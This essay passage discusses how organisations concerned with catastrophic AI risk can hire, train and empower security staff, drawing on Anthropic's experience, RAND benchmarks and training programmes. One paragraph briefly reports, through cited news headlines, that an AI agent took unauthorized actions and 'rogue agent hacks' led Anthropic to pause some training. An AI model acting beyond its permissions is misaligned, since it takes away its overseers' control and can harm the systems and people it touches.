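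Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from its models, did something like this by setting out threat models and security targets. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that these were especially valuable in helping the security team set priorities and motivate changes. This is the company's view of its own policy, but the idea is easy to copy, and a thirty-person organisation could probably fit its version on two pages.

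Some professionals will resist the briefing because they have heard years of exaggerated sales pitches about AI, and because employers have always paid them to worry about ransomware, regulators and lawsuits. Training a small model and manipulating it themselves may persuade them more than reading an essay about catastrophe. An engineer's first draft policy is a good early check on whether they will apply the threat model unsupervised. If it justifies every rule by fines and lost business, the briefing hasn't worked, and the organisation should repeat it before the engineer starts buying equipment.

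### Giving them authority

Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulations and business standards, and that it is not uncommon for those staff to realise they are achieving very little. An experienced professional who realises this can easily get another job. Before they leave, directors will probably have exempted themselves from rules that apply to everyone else, and recommendations will have gone unanswered for months.

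The head of security at the thirty-person organisation therefore needs a budget, the right to refuse exceptions and direct access to the board. These matter most when security conflicts with other work. When Anthropic appointed Rahul Patil as chief technology officer, it put him in charge of security, product engineering and several other areas. One executive can settle disputes between security and product quickly, but may also be under pressure to ship the product. A security chief who reports to such an executive needs a way to take a serious disagreement higher, or the veto that RAND recommends at SL4.

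Formal power won't be enough if the rest of the staff work around the rules. Anthropic expected its next security standard to change every aspect of employees' daily work, so the security team spent a lot of time building partnerships with other teams, especially researchers. One of the main changes required more than one person's approval for sensitive access. Anthropic says this was well received because its staff already reviewed each other's work. A new head of security could start with a control that resembles something colleagues already do, and leave the least popular changes until people have found the first ones bearable.

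### How Anthropic built its team

In 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. By February 2024, it had a few dozen people under Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and it expected to double soon. In May 2024, Anthropic said that about 8 percent of its employees worked on "security-adjacent areas". That exceeds RAND's 5 percent benchmark for SL3, although "security-adjacent" may include people whom RAND wouldn't count. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were still between SL2 and SL3, so a large team doesn't show that a company has reached the corresponding security level.

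Anthropic recruited from industry again in 2025, when it appointed Vitaly Gudanets as chief information security officer. Gudanets had spent nearly four years in the same job at Netflix and more than a decade at Google, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Clinton stayed on as his deputy, so Gudanets had a colleague who knew the company's systems and threat model. This resembles pairing the bank engineer with a colleague who understands the risks.

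Anthropic could offer almost everything that Open Philanthropy couldn't: recognisable jobs, a large technical project and, before long, many security colleagues. It was also recruiting several years later, when far more people had heard of advanced AI. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had estimated that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in posts focused on catastrophic risk, and thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years. If Anthropic's security jobs count, that company alone probably passed 25 in about five years. Its success shows that employers can recruit professionals to protect advanced AI, but it is weak evidence about a thirty-person organisation's chances.

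Besides recruiting, Anthropic moved about 150 of its product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that they joined the reliability and privacy teams as well as security, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The company didn't have to spend months searching for these engineers, and they already knew its systems. A small organisation can do the same on its own scale. If its search takes too long, the person who already looks after its laptops and accounts could spend half the week on security, with a consultant checking the work.

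## Training people who already share the concern

Nobody at the thirty-person organisation can teach security to the colleague who takes it on for half the week, or to the programmer if the organisation hires them instead of the bank engineer. Much of a newcomer's training therefore has to happen at other employers, often over several years, and some people will drop out or settle elsewhere.

### Choosing whom to train

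Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted candidates with a technical background, a security mindset, discretion and the patience to do confidential work for long periods. When a reader asked how able someone had to be, they indicated that the career would probably not suit a person who had struggled with school mathematics, but that candidates didn't need to be anywhere near genius level.

In a survey by ISACA (2025), a professional association, 46 percent of respondents said most of their security staff had come from other fields. However, only 29 percent of employers had trained staff to make that move, down from 41 percent a year earlier, so a newcomer can't count on an employer to pay for the training.

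An employer can check aptitude cheaply. Bloomfield suggests trying free hacking exercises, or building a web server and securing it. The thirty-person organisation could pay the programmer to spend a weekend building and securing such a server, then ask for a list of ways to break into it. If the list contains ten ingenious software attacks but doesn't mention a colleague's reused password, the programmer mainly needs to learn how attackers work.

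The employer should also ask what the programmer will do if no suitable job turns up. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended the switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

### The first security job

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was that newcomers should train in a top industry team, such as Google's, or "maybe" at an intelligence agency such as the NSA or GCHQ. The people they had consulted disagreed about this. One commenter expected junior government jobs to offer less choice of problems and weaker mentoring. One of the authors replied that a security clearance might give someone access to classified knowledge about repelling state attackers. Such knowledge would help someone who wanted to work at SL3 or above, where RAND wants teams to include people with experience of these attacks.

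In 2023, Bloomfield recommended entry-level defensive jobs, such as security analyst, because they cover many parts of an organisation's security. People who couldn't get one could start in IT support. Bloomfield advised spending the first few years at an employer that already manages security well, where beginners can ask experienced colleagues what is feasible. Small organisations working on catastrophic risk often can't offer that much mentoring.

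By 2026, 80,000 Hours was advising beginners to become expert quickly in one subfield, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. It also suggested research fellowships, such as MATS, Astra and SPAR, or a job at a leading research centre. This advice covers only AI, which 80,000 Hours considers urgent, and it suits future researchers better than future heads of security. After two years on hardware verification, the programmer might be valuable to a research team but not know how to remove an intruder from the office email system. A future head of security should follow the 2023 advice.

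Some established employers teach very little. *Information security*, a newcomer's account of a year at a large consulting company, describes projects that consisted of asking whether a client had installed a certain product and, if not, reporting that the client was insecure.

Other projects scored a client's security from 1 to 5 based on the consultants' impressions, then did arithmetic with the scores. The newcomer mostly learned to handle administration and make slides, and recommends self-study instead. Five projects are too few to judge a whole industry, and self-study doesn't involve real attackers. But before accepting a job, the programmer should ask what the last junior hire did in their first year and who checked the work.

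A commenter on the 2019 post said a first job should provide good technical mentoring, real attacks to respond to, practice at attacking, and experience of introducing security measures with non-technical colleagues. A commenter on Bloomfield's review warned newcomers against practising attack for years as preparation for defence. A defender has to keep many ways in closed without stopping everyone else from working, whereas an attacker needs only one. Bloomfield adds that only very large organisations employ their own attackers. After a few months of hacking exercises, the programmer would probably know enough about break-ins that running real systems would be a better use of time.

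The programmer may not find a junior job. ASIS International (2024) reports a survey in which more than 30 percent of security teams had no entry-level staff. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 929 managers who had recruited junior staff, and about a third required beginners to hold a certificate that takes five years of paid experience to earn. Moving into security from another department may be easier. Of the same managers, 22 percent had found security staff that way. One reader of the 2019 post, for example, was about to start a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

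### How long it takes to become useful

ISC2's *Organizations Must Amend Early Career Hiring Practices* (2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that 56 percent of managers said beginners typically need four to nine months of training to handle tasks independently. Answers were similar in an earlier survey, covered by Security Today's *(ISC)² Research Finds Employer Hiring Practices Must Evolve* (2022), in which 37 percent estimated six months or less and half said up to a year.

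These estimates are for modest tasks. Only 18 percent of the managers in the 2025 survey thought an entry-level employee could handle cloud security, for example. The managers were judging their own trainees, and ISC2 sells certificates to beginners, so both had some reason to be optimistic. The surveys suggest that the programmer could be useful to a supervisor within a year, but they don't show when the programmer could work unsupervised.

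Jason Clinton, who then led a security team at Google, described a longer programme in *EA Infosec* (2023). It retrained general software engineers for security work on Clinton's team over 18 months. The engineers spent the first five months on theory, and also did practical work and shadowed security reviews. Clinton called the programme successful but didn't say how many people started, how many finished or how they were tested.

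Those engineers had expert colleagues, so 18 months is probably optimistic for the programmer. A head of security also needs to know more areas and to have dealt with some real breaches, so the four years in the earlier worked comparison seem reasonable for that job, though nobody has measured how long it takes.

### What short programmes can add

Clinton turned the theory part of the Google programme into a reading group for people interested in effective altruism. Several other programmes now teach AI security. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) invited AI safety researchers and engineers to London, and *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* (2026) announced a second round. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* teaches defensive measures, and *Heron AI Security Fellowship* advertises part-time research in small teams.

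| Programme | Length | Experience required | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton's reading group, 2023 | 11 meetings over 22 weeks; 22 to 33 hours with the reading | About three years of engineering | Discussing a book on how Google secures its systems |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London, 2025 | Four weeks | Machine learning; little or no security | Exercises in pairs, then a project with a mentor |
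| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, 2026 | Seven days | Professional security experience | Attacking and defending AI systems |
| AI Security Forum's bootcamp | Two to six weeks | No security background | Setting up one defence a day in a lab |
| Heron's fellowship | Four months, at 8 to 30 hours a week | Strong security or cryptography background | Research with expert advisers |

The AI Security Bootcamp started by teaching newcomers but now recruits professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 447* advertised another round for professionals in San Francisco in October 2026. The Singapore announcement didn't explain the change or give any results from London. The organisers may have found that professionals benefited more, or they may have had more demand from them.

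A bootcamp can still give the programmer a useful introduction. On one day of AI Security Forum's course, participants study the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and then build a system that checks every attempt to gain access, wherever it comes from. But the exercise doesn't give them practice in dealing with colleagues who are locked out by a new system just before a grant deadline.

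None of these programmes appears to have published how many participants later got security jobs or how well they performed in them. Readers asked how Clinton's first reading group had gone, but no one answered them in the comments on the announcement.

General AI safety fellowships have published more about their graduates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring and training in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships this year. MATS reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. According to the review, the figure could well be lower across all fellowships, especially short or remote ones. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so some of their graduates would probably have entered the field anyway.

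Staying in AI safety doesn't show that someone can defend a network. Nor do satisfaction scores, such as the average of 8.9 out of 10 that 27 participants gave a 2025 course by ARENA, which teaches machine learning for AI safety. A better test would be for a security professional to grade participants, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, on the same practical exercise before the course and a year after it.

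The review found very few programmes for AI security. It also found too few senior researchers to mentor fellowship graduates, so employers choose people who can already work without much supervision. Security newcomers may have an even harder time because, as 80,000 Hours warns, their colleagues in AI safety may have no security experience. A funder that wants to pay for another bootcamp should also consider paying professionals to review the graduates' work for a year afterwards.

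### Before someone works alone

Bloomfield says a lone security specialist is most useful if they understand laptops, cloud systems, applications and staff accounts. The thirty-person organisation could ask an outside professional to watch as the programmer restores a deleted folder from a backup and finds every account a former employee can still use. The programmer should then lead an exercise in which an intruder is already reading the director's email. ISC2 found that 84 percent of organisations use skills tests for junior applicants, so a test like this shouldn't seem strange.

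The email exercise is the most important because a real intruder may break in while the adviser is asleep. The professional should check whether the programmer preserves the evidence, cuts off the intruder's access and admits what they don't know. A programmer isn't ready if they change one password and declare the system clean.

The programmer should also write a threat model, which the professional checks for missing attackers and a biologist checks for missing documents. They should then introduce one inconvenient rule and see whether colleagues are following it a month later. Bloomfield thinks communication can matter as much as technical knowledge, and skill at it is hard to judge from an interview.

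### Moving into a catastrophic-risk post

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* said that security skills would be valuable even if readers never found a high-impact job. That is good for trainees, but it also means other employers will compete to keep them. Clinton guessed that leaving a top-paying technology company for a start-up, then returning two years later when it failed, would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings. That guess was about unusually well-paid people, and most security staff would lose far less.

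An organisation that hopes to hire the programmer in three years should therefore stay in touch. It could pay for a day of advice every few months and agree on a date to discuss a permanent job. Clinton also agreed that guaranteeing people an income if their new employer closed would make such offers more attractive.

There are more jobs to move into than there were in 2019. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected demand to pass 25 security experts within ten years and thought more than 75 was plausible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 683 listed information security among the main skills, including nearly half of the postings from AI companies (314 of 645).

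The number of postings may differ from the number of jobs, since an employer may advertise one job twice or hire several people through one advert. Some of these jobs may also have little to do with catastrophic risk. But even if only one posting in nine was for a separate job of the kind described in 2019, there would have been about 76 such jobs over three years. Chaver's estimate that about 120 people have contributed to this work also suggests that demand has passed 75, several years early.

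Most of this demand may be out of reach for a beginner. The job board's labels show which skills a post needs but not how much experience, so an advert for a senior engineer counts the same as one for a trainee. In the wider security market, Cisco reports that senior-titled postings grew 65 percent in the six months to March 2026, while junior-titled ones grew 5.9 percent. The 683 postings are therefore more encouraging about the programmer's prospects for a second security job than for a first.

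### What AI does to junior training

In April 2026, Anthropic let a small number of partners use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, instead of releasing it to the public. If AI systems can do this at scale, a newcomer who spends two years learning to find common software flaws may be training for work that employers no longer need people to do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the value of new security programmes depends partly on how such systems change the work, and calls for a good forecast of that change.

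Employers had begun to change junior jobs before Mythos. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 people, which the institute presented in March. Among organisations where AI had changed roles, 32 percent had reduced security analyst roles, where beginners have traditionally learned. Only 16 percent of organisations reported cutting headcount. Four percent found entry-level posts the hardest to fill, compared with 27 percent for posts needing at least 15 years of experience.

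Newer figures suggest the same. NIST's July 2026 slides, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI*, include an ISC2 survey in which 56 percent of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level security roles over the past year, while only 12 percent said it had increased demand. Yet 53 percent agreed that AI was creating new kinds of entry-level role. The survey measured opinions rather than job numbers, and the slides don't separate the effect of systems like Mythos from that of more ordinary AI tools.

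In the same survey, about 65 percent of respondents were spending more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations, and 63 percent were spending more time checking AI output. This suggests that juniors should learn both skills. A beginner can produce a plausible security plan with AI in minutes, but may not notice that it leaves the most dangerous folder open to everyone. AI could therefore shorten the programmer's training in routine tasks without shortening the time it takes to develop good judgement.

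Employers can protect some of that learning. When an alert comes in, a supervisor could ask the programmer to write down what happened and what to do next before seeing the AI system's answer, and then discuss any differences. This takes longer, so a busy team will be tempted to skip it. The programmer should ask in the job interview whether the team does this, because a junior job that consists of approving an AI system's decisions may teach them very little.
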